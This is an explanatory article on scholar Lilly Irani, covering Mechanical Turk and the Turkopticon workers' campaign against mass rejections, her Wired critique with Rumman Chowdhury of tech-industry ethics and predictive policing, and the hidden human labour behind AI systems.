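# Lilly Irani's criticism of AI ethics, technology industry narratives and the AI risk debate

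## Who is Lilly Irani, and what experience does her criticism draw on?

Lilly Irani is an Iranian-American scholar of technology and work, a professor of communication at the University of California, San Diego, and a former Google designer. Her best-known research is on data work, the human labour of labelling, cleaning, checking or producing the data companies use to train and test AI systems. She also co-founded Turkopticon, an organisation of data workers. She argues that the technology industry credits a few innovators with what many people make, and that it treats ethics as a matter for experts when the real issue is who holds power. She has also commented on the risks of AI, though less often and less systematically.

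Irani earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, finishing in 2004. She spent four years at Google as a user experience designer, the person who decides what a product's screens show and how people move through them, before starting a doctorate in informatics at UC Irvine. She finished it in 2013, and UC San Diego hired her that year. In 2023 she became the first faculty director of the university's Labor Center. Her field is science and technology studies (STS), which looks at how science, technology and society shape one another.

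Some of Irani's later themes go back to a small job at Google. The company checked whether advertisements on its search pages linked to pornography or alcohol sales, and it hired people in India to review the cases that software could not settle. In Irani and Sengul-Jones's interview *Difference Work*, she recalls having to design the screen that advertisers saw while they waited, and to word it so that they learned Google was checking the link but not that humans were doing it. Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon*, adds a family reason for her interest, which is that her mother did undervalued secretarial data work in the 1970s. All of this is recollection, and the Google part concerns one company in the early 2000s. Still, Amazon's new marketplace caught her attention in graduate school because she had already worked on something like it.

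### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026, was an online marketplace for microwork, which is data work split into very small tasks that are each paid separately. The name comes from an 18th-century chess-playing "machine" with a man hidden inside. Estimates of the marketplace's size vary. Amazon reported more than 500,000 workers in 2011, as Silberman and Irani (2016) note in *Operating an Employer Reputation System*. A 2020 study that Irani (2026) cites in *Algorithms of Suspicion* found about 120,000 registered workers, of whom only 30,000 were active in a given month.

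A requester (the site's word for a person or organisation with tasks to hand out) wrote instructions, set a price per task and chose which workers could take it. In one of Irani's examples, a company scanned shopping receipts into budgeting software, and workers typed out the receipts that were too faded for its algorithms. A worker picked a task from a list, filled in a web form and submitted it. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the result, after which Amazon approved it automatically. Workers were paid only for approved work, but requesters could keep the work they rejected. *Taking A HIT* (2016), an academic study from outside Turkopticon, describes the same right to reject work without paying, and describes Amazon as a company that provided the venue but otherwise did not intervene.

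Each decision also affected the worker's approval rating, which Amazon defined as the percentage of submitted tasks that requesters had approved. Amazon kept the rating at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 tasks, because a single rejection would otherwise change it sharply. Requesters used the rating to filter workers. They could set a minimum and recruit a thousand people in a day without reading any applications, so the rating largely determined which tasks a worker could take next.

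Workers had little legal protection. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, they were independent contractors, not employees of Amazon or the requester. In the United States, independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay, workers' compensation or unemployment insurance, according to the P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Mechanical Turk*. Bargaining together is also risky because, Irani explains, American antitrust law treats each contractor as a small company, so workers who agree on a common rate can be accused of price fixing. A court might decide that Amazon and the requester jointly employed the worker, but such cases take years, and most people on the site needed the money for necessities.

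### What a mass rejection does

Sherry Stanley, a worker in rural West Virginia who later became Turkopticon's first lead organiser, once did about 80 simple tasks for a single requester. When she checked her dashboard after doing a few surveys, she found more than 80 rejections. Neither the requester nor Amazon answered her. Workers call it a mass rejection when a requester refuses to pay for a large batch of finished tasks. The refusals also lower the workers' approval ratings.

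This does more damage to newer workers. For example, 80 rejections would lower the approval rate of a worker with 500 approved tasks and a clean record from 100% to about 86% (500 out of 580). A veteran with 100,000 approved tasks would still be above 99.9% (100,000 out of 100,080). The veteran would lose some pay but could carry on, while the newer worker could no longer take any task whose requester asks for, say, 95%. To get back to that level, she would need 1,020 more approvals without another rejection (1,520 out of 1,600). She would have to earn them on the tasks still open to her, which Irani describes as the worst-paid on the site.

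In *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, Turkopticon's petition to the site's managers, the workers proposed a modest remedy. When a requester rejects all work, only the first ten rejections a day would affect a worker's rating. The requester could still refuse to pay for all 80 tasks, but the newer worker's rating would be 500 out of 510, about 98%, and most of the site would stay open to her.

One objection is that a cap would also protect people who submit random answers, and the workers accepted that there are bad workers and that requesters need some way to reject them. The strength of this objection depends on what "all work" means. If it means a requester's whole batch, the cap does almost no harm, because a blanket rejection is very little evidence about any one person in it. If it means all the work of a single worker, the cap would also help a cheat, though the cheat would still go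 unpaid.

Amazon advised requesters to be fair and said it was inappropriate to penalise a worker for a mistake caused by unclear instructions. It also let requesters reverse a rejection, but only for work submitted in the previous 30 days. Requesters still had a financial incentive to reject work, because they could keep it without paying.

### From review site to workers' organisation

Most of what follows about Turkopticon comes from Irani's 2025 chapter, and she took part in the history it describes. She raised money for the organisation, helped write some of the collective statements she quotes, and had a Turkopticon organiser review the chapter. She also says she leaves things out to avoid putting organisers at a disadvantage.

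The project began in 2008 in a course on tactical media at UC Irvine. Irani posted a survey on Mechanical Turk itself, asking workers what they liked and disliked and inviting them to draft a bill of rights. Their answers diverged wildly, Irani writes, but many agreed that they had little recourse when a requester withheld pay. With Six Silberman, a programmer, she built a browser extension that put workers' reviews of requesters next to the tasks on Amazon's own pages. The 2025 chapter dates the tool to 2009. At its peak 20,000 workers used it each month. (The chapter has all 20,000 writing reviews, which is hard to square with a total of about half a million reviews over the site's life. Irani and Sengul-Jones have them simply using it, which seems likelier.)

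After Turkopticon succeeded, journalists called it "union 2.0". Workers complained to Irani that such stories cast clever designers as the rescuers of poor, exploited people and left out what workers had long done for themselves on their own forums. Some noticed that the articles attracted new requesters looking for cheap labour. Irani makes the same objection to the technology industry's hero stories, and she reports the workers' criticism of her own project without much defence.

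By 2019 her larger worry was that ten years of reviews had not produced any organised struggle, the volunteers who maintained the site were burning out, and Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the complaints. She judged that the company had come to rely on Turkopticon and the workers' forums for the work of repair and care, without asking or paying. It is hard to tell from outside whether Amazon did this deliberately, but it does seem to have benefited for free.

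Irani found a grant and invited every worker who had ever contributed to the site to a series of workshops. Forty took part. The group decided to spend the money on training workers to organise, instead of hiring an organiser as planned, and from then on only workers could vote on key decisions. Handing over the software was harder. Irani recruited two workers to learn web programming, but soon found that the code depended on multiple servers and languages that take years to master. Off-the-shelf tools were unsuitable or too expensive, so volunteer engineers, some of them from the Tech Workers Coalition, maintained the site under the workers' direction.

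### What the campaign won

The new committee surveyed workers in 2020, and the overwhelming majority of those who answered wanted an end to mass rejections. Turkopticon said the same complaint had ranked first ten years earlier. The petition that followed gathered more than 2,200 signatures in two months, according to Turkopticon's *Newsletter 17* (2022), though the signers included requesters, technology workers and other supporters as well as people who worked on the site.

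Amazon corresponded and met with the organisers over three years but did not grant their demands. The organisers came to one meeting with a woman whose rating had fallen too low for her to keep working on the platform. Krista Pawloski, one of the organisers, recalled that Amazon's staff admitted the rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records.

The worst case Irani documents came in 2022, when a company called AI Insights rejected the work done on all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. The lost pay was only about $700 in total, so for many workers the damage to their ratings must have mattered more. Six months later, by the organisers' account, Amazon conceded that the company had made a coding error and had rejected the work unfairly, but it offered no compensation. The 30-day window in which a requester could reverse a rejection had long closed. The organisers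 also say that an Amazon representative asked them whether they knew what name AI Insights was now using. Amazon's published rules show how such a case could happen, but the organisers are the only source for what its staff said in private.

Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real*, an undated later post, describes another mass rejection in which some workers got their rejections reversed, others saw their work vanish from their accounts, and nobody could find out why. The organisers complain of "minimal communication" from Amazon. In a May 2024 newsletter, however, Krystal Kauffman, Stanley's successor as lead organiser, described a working relationship with the company. Both accounts may well be true, because Amazon seems to have been more willing to fix individual cases than to change a rule.

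Irani recounts a case in which Amazon's software suspended a mother and son because they logged in from the same house, and their shared internet address made them look like one person with two accounts. Turkopticon went to a manager and got them reinstated. The mother received a $10 Amazon gift card for two weeks of lost earnings. Irani had seen the same insistence on one login per person at Google, which made advertising agencies give up their shared accounts so that it could collect data on individuals.

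The organisers say they helped more than 1,000 workers with mistaken suspensions, a figure Pawloski gives in an essay for In These Times, *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (2026). They also sent Amazon a weekly report on requesters with low approval ratings. This work was clearly useful to workers, but it closely resembles the free repair work that Irani had objected to in 2019. The handover changed who ran it, and grants and donations now paid for some of the organisers' time, but Amazon's share of the cost does not seem to have changed.

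### Since 2024

By then, Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where companies bought data work, and many of its workers also used rival platforms. In 2024 the committee decided to represent all data workers. Its organisers joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers from several countries research their own conditions with support from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Pawloski writes that the organisers also began helping people on competing platforms.

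In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk. It gave no reason beyond "an assessment", and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) found no separate statement. Workers had about a month's notice. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, reports that only a fraction of workers saw the banner on the site and that most of those she met heard the news from one another. Dozens turned to Pawloski. Kauffman writes that Turkopticon kept helping with missing payments and suspended accounts until the end.

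The newest organising effort, Data Workers United, extends well beyond one platform. More than a hundred people met online in late November 2026 to start the network, which DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr set up with data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany, the United States and elsewhere. According to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026), a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, its models include works councils at TikTok and at outsourcing firms in Germany, an association of data labellers in Kenya and the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. Turkopticon is not on that list, though Kauffman has worked with both Turkopticon and DAIR. A philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam funds Data Workers United. The organisers hope to hold a world congress in the autumn of 2027.

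## What did she and Rumman Chowdhury say was wrong with the industry's approach to ethics?

Tristan Harris is a former Google designer and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against products designed to capture people's attention. On 9 June 2019, when he was already one of the technology industry's best-known critics, he wrote on Twitter that the world needed a new field called "Society & Technology Interaction". He argued that engineers lacked social and cultural knowledge about what they were building. Academics quickly told him that others had been studying the subject for decades. Some accused him of "Columbizing", or claiming to discover something that already exists, as three media and design scholars recount in Real Life's *The Perfect User*.

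Later that month Irani and Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who then led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, answered him in an opinion piece for Wired, *To Really 'Disrupt,' Tech Needs to Listen to Actual Researchers*. Most of it is about whose expertise the industry respects. Near the end they make a shorter but probably more important argument, that people who know a product is wrong often have no power to stop it.

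### A new field, or the old ones

Irani and Chowdhury reply to Harris that students can already learn about these questions in STS, communication, sociology, anthropology, political science, human-computer interaction and the digital humanities. They accuse him of celebrating something new while neglecting, and "even quietly colonizing", what already exists.

They blame this neglect on Silicon Valley's habit of calling technical knowledge "hard" and social knowledge "soft", and valuing the hard kind more. People dismiss what they think is easy by saying that it isn't rocket science. They write that computer science degrees regularly include one class on ethics or society, while the rest of the teaching has students program "as if people do not matter". They offer no survey of degree courses to support this, but Irani's own experience fits it. She and Silberman had written three years earlier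 that neither computer science nor human-computer interaction courses, even for graduate students, taught them the labour history they needed to understand Mechanical Turk.

Harris replied to the criticism on Twitter. Irani and Chowdhury quote him as saying that he was well aware of the existing fields and had great respect for the people who had long worked in them. His reply answers the charge of ignorance but does not explain why anyone would need a new field.

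There is a reasonable case for Harris's approach. Many engineers who would never open an STS journal listened to him, and bringing them neglected research may do more good than publishing another academic paper. Irani and Chowdhury nearly concede this when they ask what would have happened if he had looked for ways to channel engineers into social studies of computing, so the disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests. Newcomers help existing departments when they send people to their research, but may compete with them for students, posts and grants if they found a rival field.

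Chowdhury had already criticised the center's "A New Agenda for Tech" event on Twitter that April. In *Critical Discussion of Tristan Harris' Event*, a thread on the center's forum, one member accepted two of her points and rejected two others. In *Critical Affects*, Su, Lazar and Irani (2021) later examined how technology workers felt during the public backlash against their industry, and argued for more fruitful ways of dealing with critique.

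### How far the builders live from the harm

Irani and Chowdhury also argue that the industry was slow to notice algorithmic bias, in which an automated system consistently makes errors that affect particular groups or treats those groups unequally. The groups are mostly poor, working-class or from racial minorities, and their lives are remote from those of Palo Alto residents, 55% of whom were white and whose city had a median home price of $1.99 million. The home price supports this contrast, but the racial figure doesn't, because the United States as a whole was about 60% white at the time.

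Their main evidence comes from policing. The stronger of their two examples is a simulation in Oakland, California, of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. They also say that the Los Angeles Police Department scrapped its crime data programmes after an audit found discriminatory flaws.

### What the Oakland simulation found

The Oakland study is *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Police records contain only the crimes that police learn about, and for most crimes there is no independent local count to check the records against. Drug use is an exception, because health surveys measure it. Lum and Isaac combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a city map. They then compared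 these estimates with police records.

One map showed estimated drug use spread fairly evenly across the city, apart from differences in population density. The other showed drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

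The algorithm comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. In simplified form, it calculates the expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t* as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's baseline rate, and the sum runs over every earlier crime recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each record raises the expected rate immediately, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. Over time, each recorded crime adds θ expected crimes. If θ were 0.3, ten recorded crimes would add three expected ones, and twelve would add 3.6. The result is the same whether the two extra records reflect more crime or more police.

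To test what this could lead to, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would discover 20% more crime there, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The predicted gap between flagged and unflagged squares widened more than in a run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can occur but doesn't show how strong it would be in a real city.

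Oakland never used the program, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime anywhere. Brian MacDonald of PredPol told Mic in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company left drug crimes out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. He defends his product well, but he also concedes the study's main point about the data. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drugs because they could check the records against another source. She argued that reports of other crimes are probably uneven too, since some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than others. That is plausible, but the Oakland data cannot show how uneven those reports are.

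Irani and Chowdhury also left out a field experiment that was already in print. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used data from a trial in three LAPD divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small boxes to patrol, drawn up by either the algorithm or a police analyst. The map was chosen at random, and the officers did not know which they had. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

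Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution, though random assignment makes the comparison strong. The larger limit is that they compared the software with analysts' maps. If those maps already sent police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would pass the test. The trial is good evidence that the software did not make arrests noticeably more skewed than human planning did, but it does not show that either was fair.

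Two years after the Wired piece, The Markup (2021) published better evidence on where PredPol sent police. It analysed 5.9 million real predictions for 38 American cities and counties, which the company had left exposed online. In 20 of these places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. The reporters could not establish how police acted on the predictions. In the 11 places with arrest data, arrests in a predicted area were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on other days.

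Irani and Chowdhury were therefore right that the software directed police towards minority neighbourhoods. They also wrote that it did so "independent of true crime rates", but only the drug simulation supports that claim.

### What Los Angeles had ended by June 2019

By then the LAPD had ended one data programme, Operation LASER, and was still using another. LASER aimed to reduce gun and gang violence, using lists of "chronic offenders" for officers to watch and zones for extra patrols. The department stopped issuing the lists in August 2018, though the public found out only the following March, and it ended the rest of LASER on 10 April 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

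The LAPD kept PredPol, the only program that Irani and Chowdhury name. At a meeting in April 2019, a member of the civilian Police Commission asked why the department would not at least pause it during a review. The police chief, Michel Moore, answered that eliminating it would put officers at a disadvantage, Courthouse News reported. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020.

The word "discriminatory" also goes further than the audit's main findings. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, mainly criticised inconsistency and weak oversight. Analysts were supposed to choose chronic offenders using a points system, with five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, and others for violence, guns and contacts with police. Two of the eight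 police areas the inspectors visited ignored the points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 scored zero. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime.

The inspectors found that 53% of active chronic offenders were Latino and 31% were Black, compared with 49% and 34% of people the LAPD had arrested for serious violent crimes. This comparison does not show that the programme was fair, because the arrest figures would also be skewed if police arrest people unevenly. Community groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition said the programmes were discriminatory, and they may have been right, but Irani and Chowdhury attribute that charge to the auditors. LASER is also an odd example of an algorithm, because analysts drew the zones themselves on a map of past crimes.

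### Why ethical judgement is not enough

Even if every engineer had the training Irani and Chowdhury recommend, one who recognised a product like LASER as harmful would still need some way to stop it. Ethics guides people's sense of right and wrong, they write, but "it does not empower democracy in the tech world".

This separates them from Harris more clearly than the disagreement over academic fields does. His center's website advised people on how to control their phone habits and linked to apps for meditation and time management. Real Life's contributors object that such advice makes the individual responsible for the problem. A company could have better-informed designers and more disciplined users and still make the same decisions.

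Irani and Chowdhury cite as evidence #TechWontBuildIt, the slogan of a wave of protests in which technology workers used letters, petitions, slowdowns and walkouts to oppose projects they considered unethical. In the best-known case, Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on drones for the Pentagon, and Google later decided not to renew the contract, as KQED reported in *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize*. The signers of a petition called *Tech should not be in the business of war* pledged never to "just follow orders" and urged IBM, Microsoft and Amazon to stay out of military work too. By August 2019, staff at Salesforce, Microsoft and Google had protested against contracts with the immigration authorities, and Google employees had opposed a censored search engine for China, according to Fortune's *At Amazon, Google, and More,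 Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (2019).

Protest at one company can change what that company does without stopping another from building the product. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. A week later Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, reaffirmed that his company wanted the contract, and Amazon workers who objected had to start their own protest, as the Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 22* (2018) describes.

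The effect of the protests also depended on who was protesting. Google's engineers were well paid and hard to replace, yet many workers at the organising meeting KQED covered were afraid to talk to the press. Mechanical Turk workers had far less leverage, and Amazon never granted their demands on mass rejections. A veto for engineers also isn't democratic, because nobody elected them and they might block something that the affected public wants.

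Irani and Chowdhury seem aware of this, because most of their remedies reach beyond the companies. They want:

- computing students to train in the social sciences and humanities, and to respect what teachers, nurses, Uber drivers and welfare recipients know from experience
- everyone, coder or not, to learn enough to ask how software affects work and community life, and how to hold institutions to account
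- developers to work with affected communities from the design stage onwards, "even if it means putting an end to some projects"

Cross-training addresses the complaint about expertise but does little about power. Only a willingness to end projects addresses power directly, and Irani and Chowdhury do not say who would decide to end one, or who may speak for a community whose members disagree.

Motherboard's *Minority Retort* recounts that Oakland's mayor had earmarked $150,000 for PredPol, a predictive policing software, but that a veteran officer named Figueroa worried about unintended consequences. The police cancelled the purchase. Tim Birch, the police official who had proposed it, concluded that the software might reduce crime but that the side effects made it "just not worth it", according to Media Alliance's *Oakland Police Department Rejects Predictive Policing*. Ethical judgement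 was enough in this case because the people exercising it also controlled the purchase. The city council made the refusal binding in January 2021 by banning predictive policing, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL.

In Los Angeles the critics had no such control. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued for records, spoke at public meetings and, in October 2019, organised a letter against PredPol from 450 academics. When Moore ended the contract six months later, he cited the city's budget crisis during the pandemic. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that the organising had ended it. Both may have played a part, since the department had struggled to defend the program, which made it easy to cut. The campaign needed a public body that held open meetings and could order an audit, and private companies rarely have an equivalent.

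### Who gets to be an innovator

The Wired piece condenses an argument that Irani had already made at length. Her book *Chasing Innovation* (2019), which draws on fieldwork among designers and entrepreneurs in Delhi, describes an ideal she calls entrepreneurial citizenship, in which good citizens serve their country by turning its social problems into new ventures. Educated people who speak the language of design can easily meet this ideal. Poorer people tend to appear in their plans as users to study, labour to hire or problems to solve.

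One of her cases is a hackathon, where a small group tries to build working software in a few days. The pace favoured quick action among people who already agreed, and left no time to form alliances with people who didn't. This helps explain why she and Chowdhury insist on involving communities before the design is settled. Close observation like this is a good way to learn how people get excluded, but it cannot establish how common that is, or how often the resulting products helped people anyway.

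In a 2018 essay, Irani describes the same ranking on a global scale. The essay is about design thinking, a method that business schools and consultancies teach for solving problems through empathy and quick prototypes. She argues that Americans promoted it as manufacturing and technical work moved to Asia, because it gave them a reason to stay at the top. In this view, people in California had the creative ideas and people elsewhere carried them out, a division she argues was racial as well as economic. Her account explains the method's prestige better than its usefulness, since a designer in Delhi or Shenzhen may find the same techniques helpful whatever their history.

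Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, apply the criticism to themselves. They call the rescue stories that workers had complained about the "design savior complex", after the white saviours of development projects. They also give examples of what the stories left out. A worker known as Miku had been running a copy of the site for moments when the main server was slow, and other workers knew about it before the founders did. Another worker, Tjololo, wrote a tool that put Turkopticon's reviews into forum posts about good tasks.

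The two founders began refusing to cooperate on a story unless the journalist also spoke to workers. When a university instructor invited them to appear in his online course as experts on Mechanical Turk, they sent him to workers instead. They also turned down a start-up's offer to buy Turkopticon, reasoning that the workers' reviews gave the site much of its value, so it was not theirs to sell.

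However, Irani and Silberman write that "showing the creativity" of workers "is not enough," because it does not explain who ends up with the money. A start-up can praise its translators' creativity and still pay them by the item, while investors value the company more highly because it looks like a software company and not a translation agency. Irani and Silberman also quote the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who suggest that people can sometimes achieve more as citizens, through protests and boycotts, than as designers.

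## Does AI replace workers, or move and hide their work?

In 2016 Irani gave a five-minute talk called "The Labor that Makes AI 'Magic'" at a White House and New York University summit on the near-term effects of AI. In her blog post *White House / NYU AINow Summit talk*, she says she was challenging assumptions common among economists and policymakers. Her main target was *The Second Machine Age* (2014), a popular book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT.

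Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that computers are doing for mental work what the steam engine did for muscle. They expect societies to become much richer, with most of the gains going to people with scarce skills or capital, while people with ordinary skills compete with ever cheaper machines. They don't predict that work will disappear soon. They mostly recommend adapting through better schools, more start-ups and, in the longer run, a negative income tax, under which the state tops up low earnings.

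Irani objects to the view of technology behind this advice. In *What is digital labor and how does it change us?* (2021), a review of a different book, she writes that Brynjolfsson and McAfee treat technology as autonomous and leave people and institutions to adjust to it. If companies choose how to divide work between people and software, governments can regulate that choice as well as prepare people for its results. The criticism is a little harsh, since Brynjolfsson and McAfee end their book by saying technology is not destiny, but it fits most of the policies they propose.

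The best-known line about the talk, "Automation doesn't replace labor, it displaces it", comes from the sociologist Antonio Casilli, whose summary Irani reposted. He meant that computers learn to recognise text, images and sounds from people who do tiny tasks for little or no pay, so the work moves to those people. The wording is confusing because economists usually say a machine has displaced workers when they lose their jobs to it. Casilli added that anyone asked how governments should keep AI ethical might start with these workers' pay, working conditions and health care.

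### How people's work comes to look like software

Irani had already described this mechanism in *The cultural work of microwork* (2015), which draws on her four years in the crowdsourcing industry as a participant and observer. Amazon built Mechanical Turk to deal with duplicate listings on its own site. Merchants listed the same product under different names, and engineers who had tried to find the duplicates with AI called the problem "insurmountable". In her 2026 chapter, Irani gives the example of a Lamy Safari, a Lamy Safari Pen, a Lamy Safari Fountain Pen and a Lamy Fountain Pen Cartridge. Anyone who knows pens can see that the first three are the same product and the fourth is not. A current language model could also sort them with little trouble, but in 2005 Amazon had to pay people to do it.

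Willow Garage, a robotics firm, also used Mechanical Turk workers to help its "autonomous" robots with housework. In *Interrupting Invisibilities*, Irani and Silberman write that Amazon failed to replace low-status workers with machines and instead "sought to simulate machines" with hidden workers.

The interface made the simulation convincing because a programmer could order work with a few lines of code and get back the answers, each listed with the time taken and a string of letters and numbers identifying the worker. Programmers joked about the "Human API", a play on the term for the standard commands that one program uses to call on another. Dahn Tamir, who ran large batches of tasks, told Irani that reading an email from a worker cost more than the worker's pay, so he needed an algorithm to run the whole process.

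Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Mechanical Turk, told Irani that the site showed so little about workers because this saved employers from making many decisions and prevented discrimination by race or sex. That is a real benefit, but it left employers knowing very little about the people they hired. In 2018, researchers who used the site panicked over nonsensical survey answers and blamed bots. The crowdsourcing research firm CloudResearch found that the answers came from people, often in South Asia, who struggled with questions written for Americans. These workers did better than Americans on questions suited to their own knowledge.

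Investors also had a reason to prefer to see crowdsourcing companies as software businesses. At an industry panel Irani attended, the head of a crowdsourcing start-up wondered whether he ran a labour business or a software business. An investor replied that software had "a higher multiplier" and that he had hoped he was investing in a technology company. Investors can estimate a company's value by multiplying a figure such as its revenue by a number called a multiplier. A hypothetical company with $10 million in revenue would be worth $20 million at a multiplier of two and $80 million at a multiplier of eight, with the same workers doing the same tasks.

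The difference in valuation has a respectable reason, because software can serve more customers at little extra cost, while a labour business has to pay for every extra task. Irani told Sengul-Jones that start-ups got the higher price by presenting their workers as cheap, low-risk and endlessly available. She recalls a chief executive on another panel scribbling "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. However, the investor in her story plainly knew about the workers, so the company was playing them down more than hiding them. A few remarks at industry events show how some people in the business thought, but not how much the label added to valuations.

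The arrangement was also comfortable for engineers. When an email-sorting program broke, a manager named Stig Hammond gave the job to Wamique, a promising member of his support staff, and felt bad about it. Mechanical Turk offered him a way to send such work to people he would never meet. Irani argues in *Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers* that programmers and entrepreneurs owe their standing partly to employing data workers and keeping them at a distance. Her essay *Justice for "Data Janitors"* (2015) opens with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic, an idea she returned to in the title of her talk.

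Some engineers avoided this distance by keeping lists of workers they trusted and talking with them on Slack about how to improve the tasks, though workers told Irani that such employers were exceptions.

This account describes software that falls short, but it barely covers what happens when the software improves. Irani's own history includes an example of software replacing workers. In the 1940s, women translated scientists' formulas into instructions for room-sized computers, until compilers, programs that do this translation automatically, took over the work. Irani tells the story to show how historians forgot these women.

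### ChatGPT against Mechanical Turk workers

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), University of Zurich researchers Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli tested whether something similar was happening to data workers. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social networks moderate content. The labels covered each text's relevance, topic, stance and framing of the issue, with up to 14 categories to choose from.

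Three political science students, trained for the task, labelled the texts to set the standard. The researchers then gave the same written instructions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to Mechanical Turk workers. They accepted only workers in the United States with approval ratings above 90% and Amazon's "Masters" status for trusted workers. To measure accuracy, they checked whether each label matched the students' label, leaving out texts on which the students disagreed.

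ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers' on average. Two ChatGPT runs at the default setting also gave the same label more often (91% of the time) than two students (79%) or two workers (56%). Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. At those rates, labelling every text once would cost under $19 with ChatGPT and roughly $550 with workers.

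The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the agreement figures, because a model can make the same mistake twice. But the accuracy figures leave out the texts the students disagreed on, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The students were also trained, while the workers had only written instructions. ChatGPT did better than data workers used in the usual cheap way, but those workers may be capable of better results.

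Turkopticon's organisers replied on 4 April 2023, when the study was still a draft, in the Tech Workers Coalition's *Beware the Hype* (2023). They made several objections:

- the test covered only tweets, a small part of the data work behind AI
- nobody had peer-reviewed the draft
- people had trained ChatGPT and still checked its output
- a program has no access to changing norms about what is respectful or appropriate
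- such studies encourage requesters to automate without understanding how to get good results, and to see workers as "costs to be cut"

The criticism of the study's scope still holds, even though the final version added news articles. Sorting political texts into fixed categories is quite different from reading a faded receipt or judging a chatbot's medical advice. The complaint about peer review no longer applies, because the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes two later tests with similar results. In one, by other researchers, GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task and matched them on two. In the other, by a team that included Alizadeh, even open-source models did better than Mechanical Turk workers.

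The study gives some support to the point about changing norms. On tweets from January 2023, ChatGPT judged relevance correctly only 59% of the time, and it had trouble with tweets about the suspension of particular users. Gilardi and colleagues blame a lack of examples in the instructions. They may well be right, but someone still has to follow the news closely enough to know which examples to add.

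Turkopticon did not dispute the accuracy or cost figures. The fact that people trained ChatGPT gives a requester no reason to pay nine cents for a label that costs a third of a cent elsewhere. The objection to treating workers as costs is moral, and comparing prices cannot refute it.

Many workers were soon using ChatGPT themselves. The Next Web puts the share at nearly half. Requesters who paid for human judgement were therefore sometimes getting ChatGPT's output, and paying much more than it would have cost them to use ChatGPT directly.

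Mechanical Turk's closure fits both sides of the argument. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that the closure came while AI was taking over some of the simple tasks the site had offered. According to Amazon's notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), customers also lost access to its workers through two other Amazon services, one for labelling training data and one for having people review what models produce. However, the site was already losing workers to rival platforms, and Pawloski told CNBC that Amazon had put fewer resources into improving it. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies now recruiting people to train models. Some of the work disappeared and some moved, but Amazon has published nothing that shows how much of each occurred.

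People on both sides of this argument often confuse the claims that AI needed human labour to be built, that it needs human labour to run, and that it will not reduce employment. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

### Who builds AI

AI was built with human labour, and still is. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. The workers compared versions of Google's search results, rated chatbots' answers, wrote examples of good answers and tried to provoke harmful ones.

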